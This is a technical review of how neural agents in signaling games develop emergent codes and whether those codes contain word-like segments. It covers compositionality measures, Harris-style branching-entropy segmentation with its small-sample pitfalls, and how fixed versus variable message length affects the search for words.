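# Variable-length messages and the search for word-like segments in the emergent languages of neural agents

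## Signaling games, messages and double articulation

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents, usually small neural networks, develop while learning to solve a task together. The researcher gives them the task and a set of initially meaningless characters, but no human language. By the end of training, the agents use strings of these characters in a regular way, and the strings they use for a set of inputs make up their language. The field grew out of computer simulations of how human language might have evolved, and it has relied mostly on deep learning since about 2016.

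When two networks invent a code like this, it is hard to tell whether it contains anything like words. An English sentence divides into pieces that keep the same meaning in other sentences. A message such as "ddafdb" may divide in the same way, or the whole string may be an unbroken label for one object. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey of roughly ten years of this work, warn that without careful experimental design an emergent language may have no words in the familiar sense. No dictionary or native speaker can settle the question, and methods for cutting strings into pieces don't help much, because they can return pieces for meaningless input too. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE for Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, give the example of characters drawn at random, each independently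 of the last, where nobody would take the resulting pieces for words.

### One round of the game

Most experiments use a signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Lewis showed that when a sender and a receiver both gain from coordinating, even an arbitrary convention between them can be an equilibrium, meaning that it is rational for both to keep to it. For example, any string can stand for a red square as long as both agents use it the same way. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) traces much of the later modelling work back to Lewis's result.

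The reconstruction game is the variant that matters most for the search for words. In each round, the program draws an object and shows it to the sender. The sender produces a message one character at a time, up to a maximum length (in some experiments it can stop sooner by producing an end marker). The receiver gets only the message and must rebuild the object from it. If *f* is the sender's mapping from objects to messages and *g* is the receiver's mapping back, the round succeeds when *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*. The reward is usually graded, equal to log *R*(*x* | *m*), the logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns to the true object *x* after message *m*. Training raises the average reward. In the closely related referential game, the receiver only has to pick the object out of a set of candidates.

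The receiver learns by backpropagation, which computes how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error and corrects that number accordingly. This computation cannot pass through the choice of a discrete character to reach the sender, so the sender learns by REINFORCE, a reward-based gradient method. REINFORCE makes a message more probable for an object when the reward exceeds a baseline and less probable when it falls short.

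At first the messages carry no meaning. They acquire it only through repeated rounds in which some strings happen to help the receiver (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024, *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*).

The objects are often attribute-value objects, which are lists of attributes that each take one of a fixed number of values. With two colours (red, blue) and two shapes (square, circle) there are 2 × 2 = 4 objects, and a blue square is the pair (2, 1), meaning the second colour and the first shape. Three attributes of 16 values each give 4,096 objects. The format is artificial, but it helps in the search for words because the researcher knows exactly what there is to talk about. But as Bailey and colleagues point out, most measures rely on the assumption that agents who communicate successfully must be communicating about the researcher's own categories.

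A character is the smallest unit of a message, and the sender's alphabet is the set of characters it can use. A segment is a run of characters that some method treats as one unit, whether or not it means anything. Papers sometimes call a single character a "symbol", a "token" or even a "word".

### Double articulation and the size of the alphabet

Human languages have two levels of structure. Meaningless sounds form meaningful units, and these units form utterances. The linguist André Martinet named this double articulation; Charles Hockett, working independently, called it duality of patterning. Ueda and Taniguchi illustrate it with the word "apple", which refers to a round red fruit although the letters a, p, l and e have nothing to do with one. Similarly, the three sounds of "cat" can be rearranged to form "act" and "tack", and the three words have no meaning in common. *Naming a Structured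 World* (2012), a study of how such structure could arise, stresses that about forty sounds are enough for the whole English lexicon, which would be impossible if each sound had its own meaning.

Kirby and Tamariz (2022), in *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality*, give reasons to doubt that every working code comes to build its signals from reused meaningless elements. Linguists have found no pairs like "cat" and "hat", in which one meaningless element distinguishes two words, in Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, a full human language whose signs appear to be unanalysable wholes. Israeli Sign Language, which is about as old, does have such pairs. Kirby and Tamariz also count the possible languages in a model with four meanings and eight two-letter signals. Of the 4,096 languages, 1,632 are holistic, with a distinct signal for each meaning and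 no reuse of parts (ac, bd, pr, qs). Only 48 reuse their letters fully without ambiguity (ac, ad, bc, bd).

They also report that when the same two agents just talk to each other, in simulations and in laboratory experiments with people, the languages that arise are typically holistic. Languages whose parts match parts of the meaning appeared when each new generation of learners also had to acquire the code. The usual signaling game has one sender, one receiver and no new generation. Those simulations used idealised statistical learners with a built-in preference for simple languages, so the result need not carry over to neural networks, but it gives no reason to expect words by default.

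The question may not arise if the alphabet is large. Suppose the objects have two colours and two shapes, and the sender has a hundred characters. It can give red, blue, square and circle one character each, so that the character is the unit of meaning. Many experiments have been of this kind. Boldt and Mortensen note that treating characters as words rules out the study of anything below the word, since a single character has no internal structure. In their review of 245 papers, sounds and word-building were the topics studied least.

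A small alphabet may have too few characters to give each attribute value its own. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2026) allows 8 distinct characters and messages of 9 characters. In one of its settings, the objects have an attribute with 42 values, which stands for verb roots, and attributes with 2 and 3 values, which stand for grammatical properties such as tense. Two-character strings would be enough to distinguish the 42 roots, since there are 8² = 64 of them.

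Gilberti and colleagues say the constraint necessitates double articulation, which is a little too strong. It does rule out a code that gives each value of the large attribute its own character. But that setting has only 42 × 2 × 3 = 252 objects, and there are 8³ = 512 strings of three characters, so a holistic code that gives each object its own arbitrary string would also win every round. The small alphabet makes it reasonable to look for segments but doesn't guarantee that they exist.

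### Entropy, mutual information and topographic similarity

Success in the game cannot separate these possibilities. Take the four coloured shapes, each equally likely, and two codes for them:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red square | ax | ax |
| red circle | ay | by |
| blue square | bx | ay |
| blue circle | by | bx |

Both codes give every object its own message, and a trained receiver could decode either without error. In a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Code A is compositional, while Code B is only partly so.

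Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable *X* it is H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), summed over the possible outcomes. With two equally likely colours, the entropy of colour is 1 bit, and the entropy of the whole object, which is one of four equally likely objects, is 2 bits. If three in every four objects were red, colour would be easier to guess and its entropy would be 0.81 bits. If all were red, it would be zero. The modern form of Harris's method for finding word boundaries applies the same formula to the next character in a string.

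Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another: I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*). In Code A, the first character removes all uncertainty about colour and none about shape, so it shares 1 bit with colour and 0 bits with shape. If the sender instead always began with "a" for red objects but began with "a" or "b" with equal probability for blue ones, the first character would share only 0.31 bits with colour.

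In Code B the first character gives the shape, which is one bit of information. The second character alone gives no information about colour ("x" occurs once with red and once with blue) or shape, but the two characters together identify the object. Measuring information one character at a time misses the information carried only by combinations of characters, which is nearly all the information in a language with double articulation.

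In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues used mutual information to define a score for whole languages, called bag-of-symbols disentanglement. For each character, they take its mutual information with the attribute it is most informative about, subtract its mutual information with the second most informative attribute, and divide by the entropy of the number of times the character occurs in a message. The score is the average over all characters. Code A scores 1 and Code B scores 0.5, because in Code B "a" and "b" each correspond to one shape, while "x" and "y" don't correspond to any particular attribute value.

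Topographic similarity is by far the more common measure. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, brought it into work on neural agents from earlier research on language evolution. It measures the extent to which similar objects get similar messages. For every pair of objects, one counts the attributes on which they differ (the Hamming distance) and the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one object's message into the other's (the Levenshtein distance). Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, with a maximum of 1.

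The four objects form six pairs. In Code A, pairs that differ in one attribute have messages one character apart, and pairs that differ in both have messages two characters apart, so the correlation is 1. In Code B, the red square and the red circle differ in one attribute, but their messages, "ax" and "by", have no character in common. The red square and the blue circle differ in both attributes, but their messages, "ax" and "bx", are only one character apart. The correlation for Code B is −0.5, even though the first character of each message always corresponds to the shape.

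A low score is therefore weak evidence that structure is absent. Bailey and colleagues point out that "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound" mean almost the same thing but look quite different. Synonyms and free word order are normal in human languages, and both lower the score. The score also depends on the unit in which edits are counted. "Cat" and "hat" differ by one letter but are no closer in meaning than "cat" and "roof", so letter edits are mostly noise in a language with double articulation. Counting word edits would work better, but in an emergent language one would first have to know what the words were.

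Testing the agents on combinations of values absent from their training does not solve the problem either. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, reports several studies in which agents handled new combinations using languages that were not even weakly compositional.

### Why the answer matters

One reason to look for word-like segments is to compare emergent languages with human language. Linguists have long argued over how much of language comes from biology specific to humans and how much from general learning and use. They cannot settle this by experiment, because nobody may raise children under altered conditions to study their speech. With simulated agents, researchers can choose any architecture, task or partner. Boldt and Mortensen therefore see these agents as a proxy for human language, useful to the extent that their codes resemble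 it. Among the features they list as common to human languages are distinct units of meaning that recur in many contexts. Failing to find such units in emergent languages would also be informative. Ueda (2023), in the talk *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages*, treats clarifying how emergent and human languages differ as a motive in its own right.

The other, practical reason is that people may need to read what agents tell each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) argues that opaque protocols make it harder to diagnose errors, understand decisions and detect malicious or unintended behaviour. A list of segments with their meanings would be a first step towards a dictionary.

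Emergent messages can be partly translated without a dictionary. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents on games with photographs, using messages of six characters from an alphabet of 64. They then trained a translation system on the messages and on unpaired English captions. On BLEU, which scores overlap with reference captions out of 100, the translations averaged between 6.1 and 9.2 depending on the game, against 0.07 for a random baseline. They tended to name the main object in the picture but miss or garble the details. Translation quality on the same test images did not correlate between languages from different games or different random starting points, which Levy and colleagues take as a sign that each training run produces its own protocol. If so, a dictionary for one pair of agents would be of little use for the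 next, and researchers would have to search for units again from the messages alone.

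## Finding word boundaries from character statistics, 1955 to 2007

Speech poses much the same problem as a message in an unknown code, because speakers leave no reliable gaps between words. In 1955 the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed a way to find the boundaries of words and morphemes from the sounds alone. Morphemes are the smallest units with a meaning or a grammatical function, such as "walk" and "-ed" in "walked". Harris wrote an utterance as a string of phonemes, the distinctive sounds of a language. After each phoneme, he counted how many different phonemes could come next in any utterance that began with the same string up to that point.

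Harris wrote "He's clever" as /hiyzklevər/. Nine phonemes can follow /h/, 14 can follow /hi/, and 29 can follow each of /hiy/ and /hiyz/. The count then drops to 11 after /hiyzk/ and 7 after /hiyzkl/. Brent restated the rule in *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* (1999) as cutting wherever the count is at least as high as the counts one phoneme earlier and one phoneme later. This correctly puts cuts after "he" and "'s".

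Ueda explains the idea with the letters of "natural". After "n" the next letter could be almost anything. After "nat" it may be "u" or "i", and after "natura" it must be "l". Once the word is complete, the next letter starts another word and is hard to guess again. But "natu" nearly always continues with "r", while "natur" can continue with "a" or "e", so the number of likely next letters also rises once before the word ends.

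Harris had no large collection of text to count from, so he asked speakers for sentences with a given opening. *音素から形態素へ*, a later test of the idea by Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii and Zhihui Jin of the University of Tokyo, reports that he concluded the cuts matched word boundaries "very well" and morpheme boundaries "quite well". Harris also knew of failures, such as "The silo walls were up", where the count peaks in the middle of "silo" because a sentence could begin with "The sigh". Counting backwards from the end of the sentence doesn't help, since "low walls were up" produces a peak at the same place.

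### Branching entropy and conditional entropy

Harris's count gives a continuation that occurs once in a thousand times the same weight as one that occurs every second time. Tanaka-Ishii, in *Entropy as an Indicator of Context Boundaries* (2005), replaced the count with entropy, which takes the frequencies into account. For a particular string *s*, the branching entropy is

*h*(*s*) = −Σ *P*(*x* | *s*) log₂ *P*(*x* | *s*),

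summed over all characters *x* that can follow *s*. The conditional entropy for length *n* is the average of these values over all strings of that length, weighted by how often each occurs:

*H*(*n*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *h*(*s*).

Suppose that "natu" always continues with "r", that "natur" continues equally often with "a" and "e", that "natura" always continues with "l", and that eight letters are equally likely after "natural". The branching entropies are then 0, 1, 0 and 3 bits. Entropy rises slightly after "natur" and much more at the end of the word.

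In human languages the average *H*(*n*) falls as *n* grows, because a longer context usually narrows down what can come next. For example, the next character is harder to guess after "He" than after "Hello! How ar". Tanaka-Ishii shows this fall for English and Japanese newspaper text with contexts of one to nine characters.

Jin and Tanaka-Ishii (2006), in *Unsupervised Segmentation of Chinese Text by Use of Branching Entropy*, derive the boundary rule from this fall in uncertainty. If a longer context lowers uncertainty, they argue, then by contraposition a rise in uncertainty means that the context has not really become longer, so a new unit must have begun. This is a good heuristic but not a proof, because uncertainty falls only on average and can rise in a single case. Also, the average uncertainty about the next letter cannot rise when a known character is added at the *front* of a context,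 as in going from "atura" to "natura". But moving along a word adds characters at the *end*, which changes the letter to be predicted, as when "natura" becomes "natural" and the "l" is no longer the next letter. Uncertainty can therefore rise in the middle of a word, as "natur" shows, and whether rises coincide with boundaries has to be tested for each language.

Later work on agents uses the name "Harris's articulation scheme" for the tendency of word boundaries to fall where branching entropy rises. Under this scheme, any rise can mark a boundary, whereas Harris looked for peaks. A search for peaks can miss boundaries around one-character words, which are common in Chinese. If entropy rises at the start of such a word and again at its end, only the second boundary is a peak.

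### How well it works on human languages

Testing the method requires text in which people have already marked the boundaries. Precision is the share of the method's boundaries that are real, and recall is the share of the real boundaries that the method finds. The threshold is the smallest rise that counts as a boundary, and raising it usually improves precision and lowers recall.

Tanaka-Ishii first tested the method on about 2,000 words each of Chinese and Japanese, using statistics from a web search engine. For Chinese, precision passed 90% at the highest thresholds, and for Japanese it was about ten percentage points lower. Many of the Japanese errors were in verb endings and in long foreign words written phonetically. Jin and Tanaka-Ishii then took their statistics from 200 megabytes of Chinese text and tested the method on 147,026 words. 田中 and 靳 returned to Harris's original problem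 and started from phonemes. For English, they used a pronouncing dictionary to convert 100 megabytes of the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Test | Input | Units sought | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Tanaka-Ishii | Chinese characters | words | 0 | 88% | 79% |
| Jin and Tanaka-Ishii | Chinese characters | words | 2.4 | over 96% | 29% |
| 田中 and 靳 | English phonemes | words | 1.6 | 81.2% | 91.5% |
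| 田中 and 靳 | English phonemes | morphemes | 1.6 | 90.5% | 72.3% |
| 田中 and 靳 | Chinese phonemes | morphemes | 1.2 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 田中 and 靳 | Chinese phonemes | words | 1.6 | 54.7% | 86.1% |

Cutting after every phoneme would give perfect recall and a precision of about 35% on the transcripts of English-speaking mothers that Brent used, which contain 33,387 words in 95,809 phonemes. The method based on character statistics does far better than that on English, without a dictionary or any knowledge of meaning.

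These scores count boundaries rather than whole words, which is more lenient. Jin and Tanaka-Ishii give the example of a program that cuts the text "aaa|bbb|ccc|ddd" into "aaabbb|ccc|ddd". Every boundary in the output is real, so boundary precision is 100%, and boundary recall is 75% if the end of the text counts as a boundary. But only two of the three words in the output are correct, and the text has four.

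The thresholds in the phoneme tests are also the ones that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which 田中 and 靳 could identify only because they had the reference boundaries. The best threshold was 1.6 for English words and 1.2 for Chinese morphemes. The English morpheme scores come from only about 50 fragments of text because the researchers had to correct the reference boundaries by hand.

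The method also finds different kinds of units. When it starts from Chinese phonemes, nearly half of the boundaries it marks are not word boundaries, although most are morpheme boundaries. 田中 and 靳 suggest that Chinese sounds form morphemes, which then form words, while English sounds form words directly. In Tanaka-Ishii's Japanese examples, a high threshold leaves whole phrases uncut. She regards this as a strength, because one measure can reveal several layers of structure. In a language with no known words, however, a researcher who finds segments cannot tell from the entropy alone which layer they belong to.

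### The algorithm, line by line

Ueda and Taniguchi give a simplified version of the algorithm, and this is the version researchers have run on agents' messages. In the steps below, *n* is the length of the message, *i* is the number of characters skipped at its start, and *w* is the length of the context.

1. Set *i* = 0 and *w* = 1, and start with an empty set of boundaries.
2. Stop if *i* has reached *n*.
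3. Look up the branching entropy of the *w* characters that come after the first *i*.
4. If *w* is greater than 1, subtract the branching entropy of the same string without its last character. If the difference is greater than the threshold, add a boundary after character *i* + *w* of the message.
5. If *i* + *w* is less than *n* − 1, increase *w* by 1. Otherwise, increase *i* by 1 and set *w* back to 1. Return to step 2.

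The algorithm begins at the first character and lengthens the context one character at a time until it nears the end of the message. It then does the same from the second character, the third, and so on. It computes the branching entropies from counts over all the messages in the language.

Suppose two agents use "pa" for red, "ti" for blue, "ko" for square and "mu" for circle. Their four messages are "pako", "pamu", "tiko" and "timu", each equally frequent. For "pako", with a threshold of 0.5 bits, the steps are as follows:

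| *i* | *w* | Context | Possible next characters | Branching entropy | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | p | a | 0 | – | – |
| 0 | 2 | pa | k, m | 1 | +1 | boundary after "pa" |
| 0 | 3 | pak | o | 0 | −1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | a | k, m | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | ak | o | 0 | −1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | k | o | 0 | – | – |

The last character has nothing after it, and the algorithm makes no comparison there. The output is "pa|ko", which is right.

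This language is easy to segment because no character occurs in two words. If it had only three letters, the words would have to share them. Let red be "ab", blue "ca", square "bc" and circle "cb", so that the messages are "abbc", "abcb", "cabc" and "cacb". Across the four messages, "a" is followed by "b" three times and by "c" once, an entropy of 0.81 bits. The string "ab" is followed by "b" once and by "c" twice, an entropy of 0.92 bits. With a threshold of zero, this small rise is enough to correctly split "abbc" into "ab|bc".

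In "cabc" the same rise produces an error. The true boundary is after "ca", but "c" and "ca" both have an entropy of 1 bit, so entropy does not rise there. When the algorithm starts from the second character, it reads "a" and then "ab", and puts a boundary after "cab". The string "ab" is a word elsewhere in the language, but here it spans the boundary between two words. A threshold of 0.25 bits removes this error but also the correct cut in "abbc". Both languages are nevertheless perfectly compositional.

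### Several hundred comparisons for each message

Step 4 needs only one rise to mark a boundary, and the algorithm never removes a boundary once it is marked. A message of 32 characters has 30 comparisons starting from the first character, 29 from the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of 30 × 31 / 2 = 465. These comparisons cover 30 possible boundary positions, from the one after the second character to the one after the thirty-first. The position after the first character cannot be a boundary because a comparison needs a context of at least two characters.

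Later positions get more comparisons, from one after the second character to 30 after the thirty-first. If each comparison had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the method would place a false boundary after the second character 2% of the time and after the thirty-first 45% of the time. Real comparisons at the same position are not independent, so the true imbalance would be smaller, but later positions still have more chances of receiving a false boundary.

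Tanaka-Ishii's original procedure had two safeguards that the simplified version lacks. It stopped lengthening a context once it found a boundary and moved on to the next starting character. It also ignored any string with fewer than 30 occurrences in the search results. The lack of a minimum count is the more serious omission, because agents produce so little text.

### What happens when the counts are small

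*創発言語でも Harrisの分節原理は成り立つのか？* (上田, 石井 and 宮尾, 2022), in which Ueda's group first ran the algorithm on agents' messages, used 4,096 messages of 32 characters over an alphabet of 8 letters. If the letters in a corpus of this size were random, each equally likely and independent of the others, there would be no words, and the true branching entropy of every context would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible strings of five letters. Each message has 27 places where such a string can be followed by another letter, so each string occurs on average 4,096 × 27 / 32,768 ≈ 3.4 times. For six letters there are 262,144 strings and 26 places per message, so the average is about 0.4.

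A context that occurs *k* times can have at most *k* different letters after it, so its estimated entropy cannot exceed log₂ *k*. A context that occurs once always has an estimated entropy of zero, because the one letter after it appears to be certain. With two occurrences the maximum is 1 bit, and with four it is 2 bits. The estimated average therefore collapses as contexts grow longer, although the true value stays where it was:

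| Length of context | Average occurrences of each possible string | Estimated *H*(*n*) in bits | True *H*(*n*) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 232 | 2.98 | 3 |
| 4 | 28 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 3 |

A falling conditional entropy, which is supposed to reflect the growing context in human language, also appears in pure noise if the sample is small enough. It is therefore weak evidence of structure unless the fall begins at lengths where the counts are still large.

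Single values can also rise by chance. Suppose a six-letter context occurs twice, both times before "d", so that its estimated entropy is zero. If the resulting seven-letter context then occurs once before "b" and once before "g", its estimated entropy is 1 bit, and the algorithm marks a boundary at any threshold below 1. In random text this happens to about 11% of the contexts that occur exactly twice (1/8 × 7/8). Over all context lengths, that gives roughly one such rise per message in the random set, not counting smaller rises or contexts that occur more often.

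Only about 165 of the 465 comparisons could contribute to this. Nearly every random context longer than seven letters is unique, so both entropies are zero and no rise is possible. In a real emergent language, long strings may recur much more often than in random text, in which case more of the comparisons could contribute.

A high threshold gives some protection, since a rise of more than 1.6 bits needs a context that occurs at least four times. A minimum count gives more protection. With Tanaka-Ishii's rule of 30 occurrences, the random messages would keep nearly all their contexts of up to three letters, fewer than half of those with four, and almost none of the longer ones. But the algorithm could then no longer use long contexts, even where they were informative.

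Some evidence suggests that small samples are less harmful than this. Jin and Tanaka-Ishii reduced their Chinese text from 200 megabytes to 10 kilobytes and found that precision stayed at about 90% while recall fell. But Chinese text does contain words, with a boundary at nearly every second or third character, and they used no context longer than six characters. Their result suggests that the method can still find real boundaries with little data. It doesn't show how many boundaries the method would mark in a language that had none, which one would have to test by running it on random messages of the same number and length.

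### Choosing a whole lexicon instead

Segmentation by branching entropy treats each position separately, without testing whether the resulting segments make a sensible vocabulary. Brent's method evaluates the vocabulary directly. It models the text as the result of choosing a set of words, deciding how often to use each, putting them in order and deleting the gaps, then searches for the most probable way this process could have produced the text.

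In this model, a familiar word lowers the probability of the text much less than a new one does. If a word makes its *f*-th appearance as the *k*-th word of the text, the probability of the whole is multiplied by (*f*/*k*) × ((*f* − 1)/*f*)². For the fifth appearance of a word at position 100, this is 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.032. For a new word, the factor includes the product of its phonemes' probabilities. With about 50 phonemes, a new word of four phonemes multiplies the probability by less than one in a million. In compression, the length of a description is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the familiar word takes about 5 bits and the new one about 20 or more. Adding a string to the lexicon therefore shortens the description only if the string recurs. Very short words are easy to reuse, but the text then needs more of them, and each one adds to the length of the description.

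The search is difficult because Brent's transcripts have 9,790 utterances with 86,019 gaps between phonemes inside them, and each gap may or may not be a boundary, which allows 2⁸⁶⁰¹⁹ possible segmentations. The algorithm handles one utterance at a time and does not revise its earlier decisions. Brent compared it with several others, including two that place boundaries where one phoneme poorly predicts the next, and found it more effective, at least for text with known utterance boundaries and many short utterances. When agents' messages all have 32 characters, message boundaries help much less, because no message can consist of a single short word.

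Byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of units, is a simpler method that also came from compression. Zhikov, Takamura and Okumura (2013) combined branching entropy with compression, using the entropy to narrow down the possible segmentations and then searching among them for the shortest description of the text. On Japanese, Thai and English, their fast algorithm scored about as well as the best unsupervised methods of the time.

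## What a fixed message length hides, and the first messages that could end early

Harris worked with utterances that speakers end when they have said what they wanted to say. In many experiments with neural agents, the program stops the sender after a set number of characters, whatever object the sender is describing. This limits what a search for words can find.

### One symbol, a fixed string, or an end marker

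The simplest message is a single character, which cannot be divided into segments. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, showed agents pairs of photographs drawn from 463 kinds of object. The sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one character from an alphabet of 10 or 100, and the receiver had to pick the target. In the basic version of the game, the agents succeeded in at least 99% of test rounds. One of the two sender designs used only two characters, even when 100 were available, and these roughly separated living from non-living things. Lazaridou and colleagues mentioned sequences of characters as a possible extension.

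In the fixed-length format, the sender produces exactly *L* characters for every object. Chaabouni and colleagues used this format in their 2020 study of compositionality, and so did Ueda's group in 2022.

The variable-length format adds an end marker to the alphabet, usually written "eos" for "end of sequence". At each step the sender picks either an ordinary character or the marker, and the marker closes the message. Ueda and Taniguchi define the set of possible messages as

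*M* = { *m*₁…*m*ₖ : *m*ₖ = eos, *m*ᵢ ∈ *A* \ {eos} for *i* < *k*, 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *L*max },

where *A* is the alphabet including the marker, *k* is the length of the message and *L*max is the maximum length. Every message contains the marker exactly once, at the end, and the marker counts towards the length. Each of the *k* − 1 earlier positions can hold any ordinary character, so there are (|*A*| − 1)^(*k* − 1) messages of length *k*. With eight ordinary characters, that makes one message of length 1 (the marker alone), eight of length 2 and 4,096 of length 5.

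Implementations differ in what happens when a message reaches the maximum length. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), where agents played a number-guessing game, the program appended the marker if the sender reached the limit without producing it. The receiver read the message one character at a time and based its answer on its internal state when it reached the marker.

Neural networks were already producing strings one character at a time in the 1990s. In *Expression/Induction models of language evolution*, Hurford describes a 1998 simulation by John Batali in which a speaker tried each character on its own network and uttered the one that brought the network closest to the intended meaning. Hurford suggested that this procedure would probably give shorter strings to more distinctive meanings. But Batali's agents learned by observing each other, and their training did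 not depend on whether they communicated successfully.

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, trained agents to communicate successfully with strings that could end early. Earlier neural agents had sent single characters or, in one case, single bits. The sender saw a photograph and produced up to *L* characters from an alphabet of 10,000, stopping sooner if it produced a special token. The researchers tried values of *L* up to 14. The receiver had to find the photograph among 128. The agents succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

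Havrylov and Titov then examined some messages from agents with a limit of five characters. The agents used messages beginning with character number 5747 for pictures of animals, and those beginning with 5747, 5747, 7125 for a particular type of bear. In third position, 5747 did not correspond to any obvious category.

Havrylov and Titov also measured how much the receiver's confidence in the right picture fell when they removed the most important character from a message. The average fall was 0.193, compared with 0.287 for the most important word in a human caption. They concluded that the agents' characters were probably more like letters or syllables than words. The comparison is loose, because the receiver for human captions was a different model that found the right picture only 52.5% of the time. Repetition could also explain a small fall, since removing one copy of a repeated character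 such as 5747 leaves the other in place.

The experiment is less informative about length, because Havrylov and Titov plotted success against the maximum length rather than the lengths the sender chose. They showed that agents learned to communicate with strings that could end early, but they did not show how often the strings ended early.

The format did not become standard. Ueda and Taniguchi remark that most work on signaling games since 2019 has used messages of one character or a fixed length, although variable length is more natural. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) lists 111 papers with fixed length, 46 with variable length and two with both. These counts are only a rough check on the remark, because the survey also covers papers from before 2019 and some in which the agents exchange continuous signals instead of strings. They do confirm that fixed length is more common, and the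 survey criticises fixed length as not comparable to human language.

### Twenty-eight surplus characters

Ueda's group used 32-character messages for 4,096 objects. With their alphabet of eight characters, four per message would have been enough (8⁴ = 4,096). Identifying one object takes 12 bits, and a 32-character message can carry 96, at 3 bits per character.

Suppose the first four characters identify the object and the receiver learns to ignore the rest. The sender must still fill the other 28 positions, and all 8²⁸ ways of doing so (about 2 × 10²⁵) earn the same reward. The sender might repeat one character, state the same attribute several times, or produce noise.

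Repetition is common in practice. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), agents repeated characters extensively, even with large alphabets. Those agents could have ended their messages early, so a fixed length is not the only cause of filler. But a fixed length makes filler unavoidable whenever the message is longer than the content requires. A larger message space also seems to encourage waste. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, message entropy was close to the minimum the task required, but further from it when the maximum length or the alphabet was larger.

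A segmentation method cannot distinguish filler from content. If the sender states the colour three times, the method may find three segments where one would be enough. If the filler is noise, branching entropy will sometimes rise by chance. Either way, the number of segments per message partly reflects how the sender fills the spare space.

Fixed length also ties the number of segments to their size. If a method cuts a message of *L* characters into *k* segments, the lengths of the segments must add up to *L*:

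*k* × (mean segment length) = *L*.

If every message has 32 characters, doubling the number of segments always halves their mean length. Four segments average 8 characters each, and eight average 4. Human speakers, by contrast, can add "small" to "red square" without shortening the other two words.

The table covers several ways to build 4,096 objects from attributes and values. For each, it compares the shortest compositional code with the case where messages must have 32 characters. Both assume one segment per attribute and a fixed order of attributes, and the shortest code also assumes segments of equal length.

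| Attributes × values | Shortest segment | Shortest message | Mean segment length in a 32-character message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 64 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 × 16 | 2 | 6 | 10.7 |
| 4 × 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 × 4 | 1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 12 × 2 | 1 | 12 | 2.7 |

In the shortest codes, segments shrink from two characters to one as the number of values falls. In the 32-character messages, they shrink from 16 characters to 2.7, mostly because more segments must fit into the same length. This pattern therefore doesn't show that the agents prefer short words for attributes with few values.

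One remedy is to choose a shorter fixed length. Gilberti and colleagues use messages of nine characters, which leaves five surplus characters instead of 28 for 4,096 objects. *CtD* (2026), a study of how agents learn to compose descriptions from simpler concepts, suggests trying several lengths and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. It adds that this is suitable only if all the descriptions need the same number of units. Otherwise, the length has to vary from message to message.

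### What free length makes testable

If the sender can end a message early, researchers can test whether messages with more content are longer. They need objects that differ in how much content they carry, which the usual attribute-value objects do not. Every object in the 3 × 16 design has three attributes and carries 12 bits, so content gives no reason for one message to be longer than another. A better test would mix objects with two, three and four attributes. If each attribute has its own segment, messages should grow by about one segment for each added attribute.

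Another possible test is whether frequent meanings get short forms, as they tend to in human languages, a regularity known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. This test requires messages that can vary in length, and it also matters how often each object occurs. Suppose the sender gives the 4,096 objects the shortest strings available from an alphabet of eight characters. One object gets the end marker alone, eight get one character before the marker, 64 get two, 512 get three, and the other 3,511 get four. If all objects are equally frequent, the average is 3.84 characters before the marker, hardly less than the four of a fixed-length code. If the second most frequent object occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, giving the shortest strings to the most frequent objects brings the average down to 2.24. A sender that favoured short messages would have much reason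 to abbreviate only in the second case.

The most direct evidence for words would be a short message that reappears inside longer ones. Suppose "pako" means a red square, "pamu" means a red circle, and the sender uses "pa" alone when only the colour matters. Because "pa" is a complete message with a known meaning, finding it at the start of "pako" and "pamu" suggests that it is a unit there too.

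The form alone is weak evidence if it is short, because a short string can easily appear by chance. With an alphabet of eight characters, a particular two-character string appears in more than a third of random 31-character strings, while a particular four-character string appears in about 0.7% of them. A convincing test would therefore also check that the longer messages containing "pa" are about red objects.

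The end marker also gives researchers one boundary they know in advance, because a sender that chooses to stop has presumably completed its last unit. In a fixed-length message, the program may have cut off the last unit or the sender may have been adding filler. The same is true of a variable-length message that reaches the maximum length.

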